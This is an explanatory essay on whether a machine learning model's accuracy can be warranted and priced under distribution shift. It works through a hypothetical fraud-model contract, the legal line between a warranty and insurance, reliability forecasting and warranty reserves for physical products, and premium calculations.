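# Can a machine learning model's real-world performance be warranted under distribution shift?

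## What an accuracy warranty promises and how changing data can break it

Manufacturers have long given warranties on cars, roofs and appliances. Some companies now give them on machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples to make predictions, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. A performance warranty promises that the model will meet a stated accuracy on live cases for a stated period, and that the customer will receive a payment if it does not.

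The seller of a model knows how accurate it was on test data, but an accuracy warranty covers data that do not exist yet. Distribution shift is any difference between the two sets of data, and it is the main reason a model that passed its tests may fall short in use.

One invented contract will serve as the example throughout. A vendor sells a fraud-detection model to an online shop and guarantees that the model will miss at most 12% of fraud cases in any month. The shop has 1,000 fraud cases a month, each miss costs $500, and the vendor pays for every miss above 120. Before the sale the vendor ran the model on 2,000 held-out fraud cases, meaning cases kept out of its training to serve as a test, and the model missed 200 of them, or 10%. If M is the number of misses in a month, the vendor owes

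payout = $500 × max(0, M − 120).

In a month that resembles the test, the model has 100 misses and the vendor pays nothing. The vendor pays $15,000 for a month with 150 misses and $40,000 for a month with 200. The shop bears the losses from the first 120 misses, up to $60,000 a month.

### The parts of the promise

The metric is the quantity that the parties agree to measure, here the miss rate, which is missed fraud cases divided by all fraud cases. If one order in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate overall but misses all the fraud. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024), an article which argues that insurers can cover this kind of risk, switches between overall accuracy and the miss rate. Its example model classifies 90% of transactions correctly in testing, then catches only 80% of fraudulent ones in use, and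 the article treats this as a doubling of one error rate. A contract has to specify which measure it uses. It also shouldn't use the miss rate alone, since a model that blocked every order would miss no fraud. Riskified's *Form 20-F*, the annual report for 2025 of a company that screens online orders, describes a guarantee under which Riskified reimburses merchants for approved orders that prove fraudulent and also commits to approving a minimum share of orders. The example contract does not cover false alarms.

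The threshold is the level that the metric must not cross. The insurer Mosaic sets it separately for each model, according to Mosaic's Dennis Bertram in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. His examples were a property valuation within 10% of the sale price and a fraud tool that catches at least 98% of fraud. In the example contract, the threshold is two percentage points above the test result, which leaves the vendor a margin of 20 misses a month.

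The value of that margin depends on the measurement period. Suppose the model misses 80 cases in one month and 150 in the next. If the warranty measures the miss rate monthly, the vendor owes $15,000 for the second month. If it measures both months together, the miss rate is 11.5% and the vendor owes nothing.

The trigger is the measured event that makes payment due, here a miss rate above 12% in a calendar month, and someone has to establish that it happened. One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the terms of a warranty from Armilla, a company that assesses AI models and warrants the result. The customer must first notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem, so a shortfall repaired in time may never become a claim. A claim must include the data needed to reproduce the failure and access to the production version of the model.

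The payout can be based on the customer's actual loss or on a schedule agreed in advance, and it usually has a cap. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) caps it at the annual cost of the model, with no deductible. The customer therefore gets at most a refund of the year's cost, which may be small compared with the losses of a shop that relied on the model. The example contract has no cap, so if the model missed everything in a month, the vendor would owe $440,000.

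The term, or length of the warranty, is one year and renewable in the same sheet. The vendor could change the model during that year, perhaps several times. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025) advises companies to state whether the warranty covers updates and whether retraining resets it. The Armilla terms exclude any modification by the vendor that changes performance relative to the assessment.

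That is one of many exclusions, or circumstances in which no payment is due, and they determine how much distribution shift a warranty covers. One80 Intermediaries' list includes use of the model with "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading data" relative to the tested data, failures that result from an adversarial attack, and failures that arise from force majeure, which here includes disease. Read broadly, these exclusions would remove coverage for much of what a buyer of a fraud model has to fear. A thief who learns to imitate honest shoppers is arguably mounting an adversarial attack, and failures caused by an epidemic that changes how everyone shops could fall under force majeure.

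### Warranty, service-level agreement and insurance

Three kinds of contract can contain or support such a promise. A service-level agreement is the part of a service contract that sets measurable targets, such as the share of time a system is available, and it usually gives the customer a bill credit if the vendor misses them. A vendor's warranty may go further and cover the customer's loss. An insurance policy is a separate contract under which an insurer repays the vendor for what it owes under either of the other two. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes the arrangement from the seller's side, with the contract or service-level agreement stating the promise and the insurance-backed warranty funding the remedy.

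Barker, which values luxury assets used as collateral for loans, warrants its model's valuations and pays the difference when they are wrong. The reinsurer Munich Re covers Barker's liability under that warranty, so a lender with a bad valuation claims against Barker, and Barker claims against Munich Re. Riskified pays merchants itself, typically through credits on future invoices, and books the expense as a cost of revenue. The vendor in the example contract likewise has no insurer covering its warranty.

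A contract called a warranty may legally be insurance. Each US state licenses insurers, partly to make sure they have enough capital to pay, so a company that sells a guarantee may be selling insurance without a licence. New York's statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Definitions; doing an insurance business*, defines an insurance contract as an agreement that requires one party to provide a benefit of monetary value to another if a "fortuitous event", one substantially beyond either party's control, harms the other's interests. Giving warranties counts as insurance business when the warrantor does it as a vocation and not merely as an incidental part of another legitimate business.

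Courts have mostly declined to treat a guarantee as insurance when it accompanies a real product. In *Gaf Corporation v. County School Board of Washington County, Virginia* (1980), a maker of roofing materials had promised two schools to repair leaks, including those caused by poor workmanship in laying the roof. The lower court called the guarantee insurance, reasoning that a warranty covers defects in the article sold, while insurance covers outside perils such as workmanship. The Fourth Circuit looked at the guarantee as a whole and reversed, holding that a small, incidental element of insurance did not turn a product warranty into an insurance contract. In *Petro, Inc. v. Serio* (2005), Justice Ramos of a New York trial court reached a similar conclusion about a heating-oil company that promised up to $100,000 of clean-up after a spill. He found that the promise was a warranty because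 the company inspected and maintained its customers' tanks, which gave it substantial control over whether spills occurred. He also noted that courts generally treat a plan as insurance when it covers products that somebody else made or sold.

Guarantees against crime have been treated less favorably. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Product Or System Group Insurance Policies* describes a seller who etches an identification code on a car and promises a fixed sum if the car is stolen anyway. It classifies this promise as an insurance contract because the theft is an intervening fortuitous event. A guarantee against missed fraud looks similar, since a criminal acts, a security product fails to stop him, and the seller pays. A vendor could answer that its model decides which orders go through, which gives it control similar to Petro's over its customers' tanks. It is uncertain which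 analogy would prevail. Selarnick and Hoffnagle find a lack of precedent on AI guarantees, and Riskified warns its investors that a regulator might classify it as an insurer.

To stay on the warranty side, the two lawyers advise vendors to include the guarantee in the product's price, keep the limits close to that price, and exclude fortuitous events outside the vendor's control. That exclusion conflicts with the purpose of the promise, since most distribution shift is outside the vendor's control. The American Bar Association article gives the unforeseeability of drift as a reason why insurers can cover it, but the same unforeseeability makes an uninsured vendor's promise more like insurance. Armilla's product illustrates the difficulty of keeping the two separate. Its terms warrant only the accuracy of Armilla's own assessment, which ties the promise to something Armilla supplies, yet One80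 Intermediaries' sheet for the same product calls the buyer the "Named Insured" and quotes a premium.

### Three ways the data can change

X stands for the inputs to the model, such as an order's size, address and device, and Y for the correct answer, fraud or honest. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of how models of different designs age, distinguishes three kinds of shift by which part of the relation between X and Y changes.

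Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. Suppose that 800 of the shop's 1,000 monthly fraud cases come from domestic orders and 200 from foreign orders, and that the model misses 5% of the domestic cases and 30% of the foreign ones. It then misses 40 + 60 = 100 cases, the same 10% as in testing. Now foreign orders double and domestic orders fall by a quarter, while fraud stays equally common within each group. The fraud cases become 600 domestic and 400 foreign, the misses rise to 30 + 120 = 150, and the vendor owes $15,000, even though the model's miss rate for each group is the same as in testing.

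Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of cases that have each correct answer. Suppose fraud grows from 1,000 cases a month to 1,500 and the new cases look like the old ones. The model still misses 10%, which is now 150 cases. The vendor has kept a promise about the miss rate, but would owe $15,000 under a promise to pay for every miss above 120. The example contract holds the number of fraud cases at 1,000 so that both promises give the same result.

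Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, thieves might discover that small repeat orders from a familiar device are not examined, and start placing them through hijacked accounts. Orders that fit this pattern used to be honest but are now often thefts. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 cases use the new method. If the model misses 80 of those and 10% of the other 900, it misses 170 in total, and the vendor owes $25,000.

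Holzinger and Colletti note that different kinds of shift usually occur together, and that a model can perform well on held-out data from its own period but fail on later data. Riskified reports that its models have at times been less accurate than it expected, and lists new fraud methods and changes in how people shop among the possible causes. Its payments for fraudulent orders rose from 40% of billings in 2024 to 42% in 2025, mainly because of newly added merchants. That looks like covariate shift, though new merchants may well bring new kinds of fraud too.

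### What a forecast of failure has to assume

Using a test result to promise next month's accuracy requires assuming that the test cases and next month's cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, so that for any three cases P(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) = P(Z₃, Z₁, Z₂), and likewise for every other order and any number of cases. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. If the 2,000 test cases and next month's 1,000 are exchangeable, the test cases are a fair sample of next month's, and the vendor can expect about 100 misses. Under distribution shift, the probabilities depend on when a case arrives, so the assumption fails.

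A vendor who drops the exchangeability assumption might try to forecast when the model will fail, as engineers do for machines, by estimating its hazard rate. This is the chance of failing in the next short interval given survival until now. If 5 of 100 models under contracts like the example breach the 12% threshold in the first month, the hazard for that month is 5%. If 19 of the remaining 95 breach it in the second, the hazard has risen to 20%. Since the hazard rate describes only the first breach, a vendor who pays for each miss must also forecast how far the number of misses will rise above 120 and how many months it will stay there.

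Label delay, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right, complicates both approaches. A shop often learns of a missed fraud only when the cardholder disputes the charge. Riskified generally lets merchants submit these disputes for six months after it approves an order, and more than 90% arrive within 90 days. With a six-month window, the count for January is not final until July. If the concept shift described above began in January and the vendor recognised it only at the end of March, it would already have cost the vendor $75,000, at $25,000 a month. The miss rate is also hard to calculate because its denominator includes fraudulent orders that were blocked, and nobody may ever learn whether a blocked order was really fraudulent. Riskified avoids this problem by paying for each fraudulent order it approved, while the example contract assumes that the parties can establish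 how many blocked orders were fraudulent.

People disagree about whether a vendor can forecast these failures well enough to promise a level of accuracy and price that promise. One view is that test data are enough, because an insurer can use a good record of predictions checked against outcomes to estimate the chance of a shortfall and charge for it. Sceptics hold that no credible bound exists, because past accuracy can't establish how much harm future changes could cause. A third view is that a vendor can guarantee accuracy under stated conditions, as long as someone monitors whether those conditions are still met.

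## How warranty claims on physical products are forecast and reserved

A company that sells a product with a two-year repair warranty has to estimate the cost of repairs at the time of sale. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) explains that manufacturers need monthly forecasts of warranty returns to stock spare parts, price warranty plans and set aside enough cash. This cash is the reserve, which covers the claims a company expects on warranties it has already issued. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) describes the methods for testing and assessing hardware as mature, which makes them a natural starting point for warranting a machine learning model.

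Suppose a company sells 10,000 identical routers on the same day, each with a 24-month warranty, and pays $150 per repair. For simplicity, this example includes only each router's first failure.

### Estimating a hazard rate when most units still work

The company starts from lifetime data, which record when each unit entered service and, if it has failed, when. Most units are still working when the company needs its forecast. Statisticians call the records of these units censored, because the company knows only that they have not failed yet. In an example from *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data* (2019), 69 of 1,800 installed units had failed by the cut-off date and 1,731 were still at risk.

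An analyst who ignored the censored units would badly underestimate how long the routers last. Suppose 237 of the 10,000 routers fail during the first year, at a steady pace. Their average age at failure is about six months, so an analyst looking only at those failures would conclude that a router lasts half a year. But the 10,000 routers together spent about 118,600 months in service, so the hazard rate is 237 failures divided by 118,600 months, or about 0.2% a month.

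That division works only if the hazard is the same at every age. If it changes with age, the analyst chooses a family of curves and picks the one that makes the whole record most probable. A router that failed in month 7 contributes the probability of failing in month 7, and one that still works after month 12 contributes the probability of lasting more than 12 months. The same method handles units that entered service at different times. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) applies it to aircraft engines, where 6 bearing cages had failed and 1,697 others had run for varying numbers of hours without failing.

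The usual family of curves is the Weibull distribution, whose hazard at age t is

h(t) = (b/c)(t/c)^(b−1).

The share of units that have failed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/c)^b). The scale c is the age by which 63% of units have failed, and the shape b determines how the hazard changes with age. If b is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does when badly made units fail early, so that mostly sound ones remain. If b equals 1, the hazard stays at 1/c, which fits failures caused by outside accidents such as power surges. If b is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does when parts wear out.

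All three curves in this table fit a first year with 237 failures, but they give very different forecasts for the second.

| Shape b | Monthly hazard at month 1 | At month 12 | At month 24 | Failures expected in year two | Cost of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 97 | $14,500 |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 232 | $34,700 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.40% | 0.80% | 678 | $101,700 |

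The company can tell which row it is in from the timing of the failures, but not from the yearly total. About half of the first year's failures would come in the first three months if b were 0.5, and about 6% if b were 2.

Many products have a hazard that falls at first, stays level for a long time, and then rises as they wear out, a pattern engineers call a bathtub curve. The hazard of a single Weibull distribution can't both fall and rise, so analysts may combine several. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* includes a mixture of Weibull distributions among its models. Some manufacturers reduce early claims by running each unit in the factory before selling it, a practice called burn-in, so that the weakest units fail there. They can also avoid claims from wear by ending the warranty before wear sets in. Not every product follows the bathtub curve, and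 a company needs many units in use to find out whether its own does.

A new product has no field record at all. Engineers then turn to accelerated life testing, in which they run units under harsher conditions than customers will and convert the results to normal use. For failures that heat speeds up, a common conversion is the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration factor = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

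T_use and T_test are absolute temperatures, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the reaction that causes the failure. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 40°C ages about 26 times as fast at 85°C, so a 1,000-hour test, about six weeks, represents about three years of use. If E is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only about 10 and the same test represents 14 months, less than the routers' warranty. The test also misses failures that heat doesn't cause, such as a socket that wears out from repeated unplugging.

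### How uncertain the forecast is

Tian and colleagues analyze failures among 10,000 units of a product that entered service in the same month. After 48 months, 80 had failed, and management wanted to know how many more would fail in the next 12. The best-fitting Weibull curve has a shape parameter of 1.52, so the hazard, or failure rate, at 48 months is about twice that at 12 months. The curve predicts about 32 further failures, while a constant hazard fitted to the same 80 failures would predict about 20.

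Even if the fitted curve were exactly right, the number of failures would vary by chance, with a 95% chance of at least 23 and a 95% chance of at most 42. But 80 failures can't determine the curve exactly, so these bounds are too close together. Tian and colleagues prove that collecting more data doesn't fix this. A larger group of units gives a more accurate estimate of the failure probability, but it also contains more units that may fail in future, so the remaining error in the estimate still matters as much as the chance variation. They recommend simulating thousands of data sets from the fitted curve, fitting a new curve to each, and taking the bounds from all the resulting forecasts together. This widens the bounds to 20 and 47.

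A second case in the same paper shows how wide the bounds on a forecast can be. In a group of nuclear steam generators with 20,000 tubes, inspectors had found one cracked tube in the first year, one in the second and six in the third. The operator needed to know how many more would crack by the end of year ten. Treating the fitted curve as exact gave bounds of 138 to 180 tubes. Two simulation methods that allowed for error in the curve gave bounds of 28 to 4,343 and 23 to 1,890. Tian and colleagues consider the upper bounds useful mainly as a warning of how uncertain the forecast is. It was uncertain because it was based on only eight failures, which the 19,992 sound tubes could not make up for.

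Both forecasts also assume that failure times follow a Weibull distribution, and there is seldom enough data to tell whether they do. Tian and colleagues compared the Weibull with two common alternatives, the lognormal and the Fréchet, setting all three to agree over the observed range. Beyond that range, the Weibull predicted the most failures and the Fréchet the fewest. They advise choosing a distribution based on the physical cause of failure. A Weibull suits a product that fails when the first of many similar parts fails, like a chain with one broken link, while a lognormal suits corrosion and slow crack growth. If the cause is unknown, they suggest trying several distributions, and note that analysts in doubt often use the Weibull because it is the cautious choice.

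A company can observe late failures early if wear depends on use and some customers use the product far more than others. The heavy users' units will wear out first, and their failures show how the other units will fail later.

### From a forecast to a reserve

Suppose experience with an earlier router supports a constant hazard of 0.2% a month. A router's chance of failing within 24 months is then 1 − e^(−0.002 × 24), or 4.69%, so the company expects about 469 claims from 10,000 routers. At $150 each, the claims will cost about $70,300, or $7.03 per router sold. About 237 of the failures should come in the first year. If they do, the company will have spent about $35,600 by the end of that year and will need about $34,700 for the second.

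Suppose 300 routers fail in the first year. If routers fail independently and the hazard is 0.2%, the count should be within about 30 of the expected 237 95% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to produce 300 failures, and the company should raise its estimate. Since 3% of the routers failed in the first year, it now expects 3% of the 9,700 survivors, or 291, to fail in the second. The second-year reserve rises to $43,650.

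To make this correction, the company must know how many routers have failed, but some customers report failures late. A router that breaks in December may not come back until March. Insurers call such cases claims incurred but not yet reported, and often estimate them with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that recent claims will arrive with the same delays as earlier ones. The table below gives the running total of claims for each quarter of the routers' first year, as the company knows it at the end of that year. It assumes that every claim arrives within two quarters of the quarter of failure. The figures in brackets are estimates.

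| Quarter of failure | Claims reported by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| Second | 41 | 51 | 61 |
| Third | 40 | 50 | (60) |
| Fourth | 38 | (47.5) | (57) |

The combined total for the first three quarters grew from 120 claims to 150 over the next quarter, a factor of 1.25. The total for the first two then grew from 100 to 120, a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the third quarter's 50 claims by 1.2 gives 60, and multiplying the fourth quarter's 38 by both factors gives 57. The company has received 208 claims but should expect 237 in all, so it needs $4,350 for the 29 still to come.

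If the company treated the 208 claims as all the failures, it would leave out that $4,350 and underestimate the hazard. Its forecast for the second year would then fall from about $34,700 to about $30,600. The chain-ladder method is accurate only if reporting delays stay the same. If the company opened a website in the fourth quarter that made claiming easier, customers would report failures sooner, and the old factors would make the estimated total too high.

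Overestimating warranty costs makes a company's warranty uncompetitive, and pricing the warranty too low reduces profits, according to Edie's *Accruals for Warranties and Other Guarantees*, an actuary's note on estimating these costs. The final cost may not be known until long after the sale.

### When accounting rules require a reserve

In the United States, companies must account for the liability from ordinary product warranties under a standard called ASC 460, as Deloitte's *Warranties* explains. The trade newsletter Warranty Week's *Warranty Accounting Standards* (2013) reprints the main passages. A company must record the expected cost as an expense if customers will probably make claims and it can reasonably estimate the amount. A company with no experience of its own may refer to that of other companies in the same business. If claims are too uncertain for a reasonable estimate, the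 company is not allowed to record a figure. A wide range of possible losses can also put in doubt whether the company should record the sale before the warranty expires or it has gained enough experience.

The US rules don't attach a number to "probable", according to Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*. Many other countries use the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), which defines "probable" as more likely than not. Each router has only a 4.69% chance of failing under warranty, so no single claim is probable. Under IAS 37, however, companies assess similar warranties as a class, and among 10,000 routers some are practically certain to fail. A company then measures the amount by weighting each possible outcome by its probability, as CPA Ireland's *Accounting for Provisions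 and Contingencies* (2017) describes. The $70,300 estimate follows that method.

IAS 37 also requires a reliable estimate, which the IASB expects companies to be able to make in all but "extremely rare cases". A company that can't make one must disclose the liability without putting an amount on its balance sheet. A vendor offering a new kind of warranty might be in that position if it has no record of failures and no comparable companies to learn from. The board was still discussing amendments on 18 November 2026, including changes to the costs that a company counts and the discount rates it applies (IASB, 2026).

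Some physical products already have warranties close to a promise of accuracy. Warranty Week describes performance warranties on jet engines and other motors, which set limits such as a maximum fuel consumption and may require the maker to compensate the customer if the engine doesn't meet them. The US standard treats a promise about an engine's energy savings much like other product warranties. It excludes a service provider's promise about the quality of its own services, because that promise guarantees the provider's future performance. A promise about a fraud model that runs on its vendor's computers could arguably belong in either group.

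### When units fail together

The router forecast assumes that routers fail independently. If they do, the total should be within about 40 of the expected 469 failures 95% of the time, and the relative error shrinks as the company sells more routers. A flaw in the shared design would break this assumption. If there is a 5% chance that the routers have a flaw that will make 30% of them fail within 24 months, the expected cost rises to about $89,300, but the company will almost certainly not pay close to that amount. It will pay about $70,300 if the design is sound and about $450,000 if it isn't. Selling ten times as many routers would make both amounts ten times as large, so the relative uncertainty from the possible flaw would not shrink.

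On July 5, 2007, Microsoft announced that its Xbox 360 game console had needed an unacceptable number of repairs, and extended the warranty to three years for hardware failures signalled by three flashing red lights (Microsoft, 2007). It expected a charge of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion. The final charge was $1.06 billion, which Microsoft said covered expected warranty costs, inventory write-downs and product returns. The company had shipped 11.6 million consoles over its two latest financial years, so the charge was about $91 per console.

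According to Microsoft's *Notes to Financial Statements*, the company held $10 million for all its product warranties at the end of June 2006, after it had shipped 5.0 million of the consoles. That is at most $2 a console. A year later it held $850 million. Microsoft had estimated the smaller figure in an ordinary way, from known product failures and historical experience, among other things. But the console had been on sale only since November 2005, so Microsoft had little experience of it to use.

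Part of the increase came from Microsoft's decision to cover this fault for three years, rather than from a forecasting error. The basic warranty lasted one year in most countries. A narrower measure is the line in the notes for changes to estimates on existing warranties, where Microsoft added $92 million, more than nine times its reserve at the start of the year. For comparison, Hewlett-Packard's 2012 accounts, reproduced by Warranty Week, show a change of $79 million on a starting reserve of $2,451 million, or about 3%. Hewlett-Packard sold many kinds of equipment, and its warranty costs had averaged about 3.1% of product revenue over three years.

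When Microsoft announced the charge, Robbie Bach, who ran the division, declined to name the problems or say which might remain, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Xbox 360 Repairs Will Cost Microsoft 1B* (2007). International Business Times' *Xbox 360 defects to cost Microsoft $1.15 billion* reports that the company did tell analysts they were engineering issues rather than component or manufacturing issues. That suggests a design weakness shared by all the consoles rather than a bad batch from one supplier.

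Identical products can also fail at different rates because people use them in different places. Tian and colleagues give the example of Firestone tires on Ford Explorers, which failed unusually often between 1996 and 2000. The failures first appeared in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, where it was hotter. A failure rate estimated accurately from cars in a cool country would have been too low for the hotter ones. Manufacturers can allow for such differences if they record them. The warranty data in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* cover 63,132 systems and include each one's model, country and retail location, because some products fail more often in certain regions or get more use in summer.

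### What makes a failure rate estimable

A company can estimate a physical product's failure rate and set a defensible reserve when the following conditions hold at least roughly. A vendor who wants to use the same methods for a model's accuracy has to check whether they also hold for the model.

1. The company can say exactly what counts as a failure and how to measure exposure to it. Hong and colleagues note that calendar time isn't always the best measure, and that miles driven or cycles of use may be better.
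2. It has records of many similar units, including those that still work, and enough of them have failed to show how the hazard changes with age.
3. The causes of failure are stable, so that the pattern in the data continues into the period the company has to forecast. Knowing the physical cause helps most when the forecast goes well beyond the ages already observed.
4. Customers will use future units under conditions like those in the records, or the company knows how a difference in heat, workload or design changes the rate.
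5. Units fail mostly independently of each other, so that selling more of them makes the total cost more predictable.
6. Customers report failures after a fairly regular delay, and the company can predict the cost of each claim.

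## What a price for guaranteed accuracy has to contain

Under the fraud-model contract, the vendor pays $500 for each miss above 120 among 1,000 monthly fraud cases. The model missed 200 of the 2,000 cases in its test. To price the contract, the vendor has to estimate how much it will pay out. It can start with chance variation from month to month, then add the possibility that the test result was wrong, and then distribution shift. The test set lets it estimate only the first two.

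### Chance variation and test error

Suppose the model's true miss rate is exactly 10% and nothing about the fraud changes. The model will miss 100 cases in an average month, but some months will be worse. If misses are independent, their standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. Using a normal curve as an approximation, the expected number of misses above the threshold is

σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

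where σ is the standard deviation, z is the distance from the average to the threshold in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The threshold is 20 misses above the average, so z is about 2.1 and the formula gives 0.06 misses. At $500 a miss, chance variation costs the vendor about $30 a month. In practice it pays nothing in about 98% of months and around $1,700 in each of the others.

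The vendor knows only that the model missed 10% of 2,000 test cases, so the true miss rate may differ. The standard error of that result is 0.67 percentage points, or 6.7 misses a month. Adding the variances for chance (90) and test error (45) gives a standard deviation of 11.6 misses. The same formula gives 0.2 misses above the threshold, or about $100 a month and $1,200 a year.

Error in the test result affects every month in the same direction. If the true miss rate is 11%, the vendor should expect to pay about $400 a month for the whole year. If it is 12%, which is three standard errors above the test result, the expected payment rises to about $2,050 a month, or $24,600 a year. Using 20,000 test cases instead of 2,000 would reduce this risk, but the expected cost of the first two layers would fall only from $100 a month to about $35, saving less than $800 a year.

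### A shift in the data

Some buyers also want cover for changes in the data. Munich Re's cover for MKIII's credit-union loan model, for example, includes losses from data drift and shifts in borrower behavior. An insurer that offers this needs a third layer in its price.

Suppose a shift doubles the fraud model's miss rate to 20%. The hijacked-account fraud described earlier would do this if it made up about 143 of the month's 1,000 cases and the model missed 80% of them. At 200 misses a month, the vendor owes $40,000. Chance hardly matters any more, because the average number of misses is more than six standard deviations above the threshold.

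The expected yearly cost of such a shift is

yearly chance of a shift × months it lasts × $40,000.

If the chance of a shift is 10% a year and a shift lasts three months, this layer costs $12,000 a year. If the chance is 30% and a shift lasts six months, it costs $72,000. The first two layers together cost $1,200 a year, so the shift accounts for 91% of the expected payout in the first case and 98% in the second.

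These figures assume that at most one shift begins each year and that the contract doesn't end during it. If shifts are equally likely to begin at any time, a one-year contract covers only 4.5 months of a six-month shift on average, and the $72,000 falls to $54,000. A vendor that renews the contract on the same terms pays the rest in the following year.

The price therefore depends mostly on how often shifts occur and how long they last, and the test set contains neither number. All 2,000 cases came from before the sale, so they describe only one set of conditions. How much a shift would raise the miss rate is also unknown. A shift that raised it to 15% would cost $15,000 a month instead of $40,000. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies the reliability of systems that may decline to answer, limits all its formal guarantees to the distribution used for certification. Even two samples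 from one collection can differ a good deal. In the paper's data on requests to a digital assistant, 6.25% of requests in the evaluation pool were outside the assistant's scope, compared with 18.18% in the official test mixture.

Covering more transactions doesn't solve the problem either. Slides for a reinsurance seminar by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe an insured model as "a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate", with potential for both diversification and accumulation. In the fraud contract, chance errors tend to average out as transactions increase, while losses from a shift add up. Suppose the shop had 10,000 fraud cases a month and the threshold were 1,200 misses. The first two layers together would cost about $36 a month, less than for the smaller shop, because chance variation is smaller relative to the margin. A month under the shift would cost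 $400,000, ten times as much as for the smaller shop.

### From expected payout to premium

A vendor that charged only the expected payout would have too little money in a bad year. In the milder case it would collect $13,200, and one year in ten it would owe about $120,000. It needs capital to cover the difference, and whoever provides the capital wants a return on it. The full premium is therefore

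premium = expected payout + expenses + cost of capital × (CVaR − expected payout).

CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst x% of outcomes, here the worst 5% of years. The formula subtracts the expected payout because the customer has already paid it. The cost of capital is the yearly return investors require, as a fraction of the amount they put at risk.

A simpler measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that the vendor will exceed in only 5% of years. If the chance of a three-month shift were 4% a year, value-at-risk would include none of the $120,000, because more than 95% of years would have no shift. CVaR would be at least $96,000, because four-fifths of the worst 5% of years would include a shift.

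The table below assumes expenses of $5,000 a year and a 10% cost of capital. Each shift raises the miss rate to 20%, and the expected payout includes the $1,200 for the first two layers.

| Yearly chance of a shift | Duration | Expected payout | CVaR | Capital charge | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | $13,200 | $120,000 | $10,700 | $28,900 |
| 30% | 3 months | $37,200 | $120,000 | $8,300 | $50,500 |
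| 10% | 6 months | $25,200 | $240,000 | $21,500 | $51,700 |
| 30% | 6 months | $73,200 | $240,000 | $16,700 | $94,900 |

The same test result is compatible with all four premiums. Tripling the frequency raises the expected payout but lowers the capital charge, because customers pay for more of the bad years in advance. Doubling the duration raises both.

Uncertainty about duration raises the premium further, even if the vendor knows the average. Suppose half of shifts last one month and half last five. The average is still three months, so at a 10% yearly chance of a shift, the expected payout is still $13,200. But the worst 5% of years now have a five-month shift, which costs $200,000, so the capital charge rises from $10,700 to $18,700.

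Capital costs much less for the routers in the previous section, if they fail independently. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is about $6,500 above the expected $70,300 in claims. At 10% a year, that $6,500 of capital would cost $650, or about 1% of the expected claims. For the fraud model in the first row of the table, the capital charge is about 81% of the expected payout. Selling warranties on many models would lower that percentage only if their data did not all shift together.

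A cap on the payout makes the price much less sensitive to the unknown numbers. If the contract limited the vendor's payments to $60,000 a year, a shift would reach that limit after a month and a half, and the vendor would pay the same whether it lasted three months or six. The premium would be about $17,500 at a 10% yearly chance of a shift and $28,300 at 30%, compared with a range of $28,900 to $94,900 without the cap. The customer would bear the rest of the loss, which in a six-month shift is $180,000 plus the loss from the first 120 misses a month.

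*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of what AI insurance covers and excludes, finds a similar structure in the public descriptions of Munich Re's aiSure. The insurer limits its exposure on each guarantee, requires regular reports, and charges by volume. Charging by volume would turn the $28,900 premium into about $2.40 per fraud case. This would adjust the premium to the size of the shop, but the insurer would still have to choose the frequency and duration used to calculate the $2.40.

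### Where the missing numbers might come from

Some pricing models assume that the insurer already has these numbers. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) derives an optimal contract for an insurer that knows the distributions of losses and of the remaining uncertainty about the AI system. The insurer can't observe how much effort the AI company makes. The contract consists of a premium and a coverage level, the share of the loss that the insurer pays.

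That share can affect how long a shift lasts. Suppose the fraud-model vendor could spend $20,000 on retraining to end a shift two months early and avoid $80,000 in payouts. If an insurer covers 80% of the payouts, retraining saves the vendor only $16,000, which is less than it costs. If the insurer covers 70%, the vendor saves $24,000 and has a financial reason to retrain. An insurer that estimated the duration of shifts from uninsured vendors would set its price too low if its own contracts made vendors slower to repair their models.

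*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms adopt AI with and without insurance, builds its premium from expected loss, a load for stress losses and a load for expenses. It sets the stress load by multiplying an assumed tail factor of 12 by an assumed weight of 0.13 and adding 1, which gives 2.56. It also applies an overall pricing multiplier of 2.95 and tests values from 2.65 to 3.25. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing markets in a simulation, but a vendor can't base its price on them. In the table above, the premium is 2.2 times the expected payout in the first row and 1.3 times in the last, so no single multiplier would fit both.

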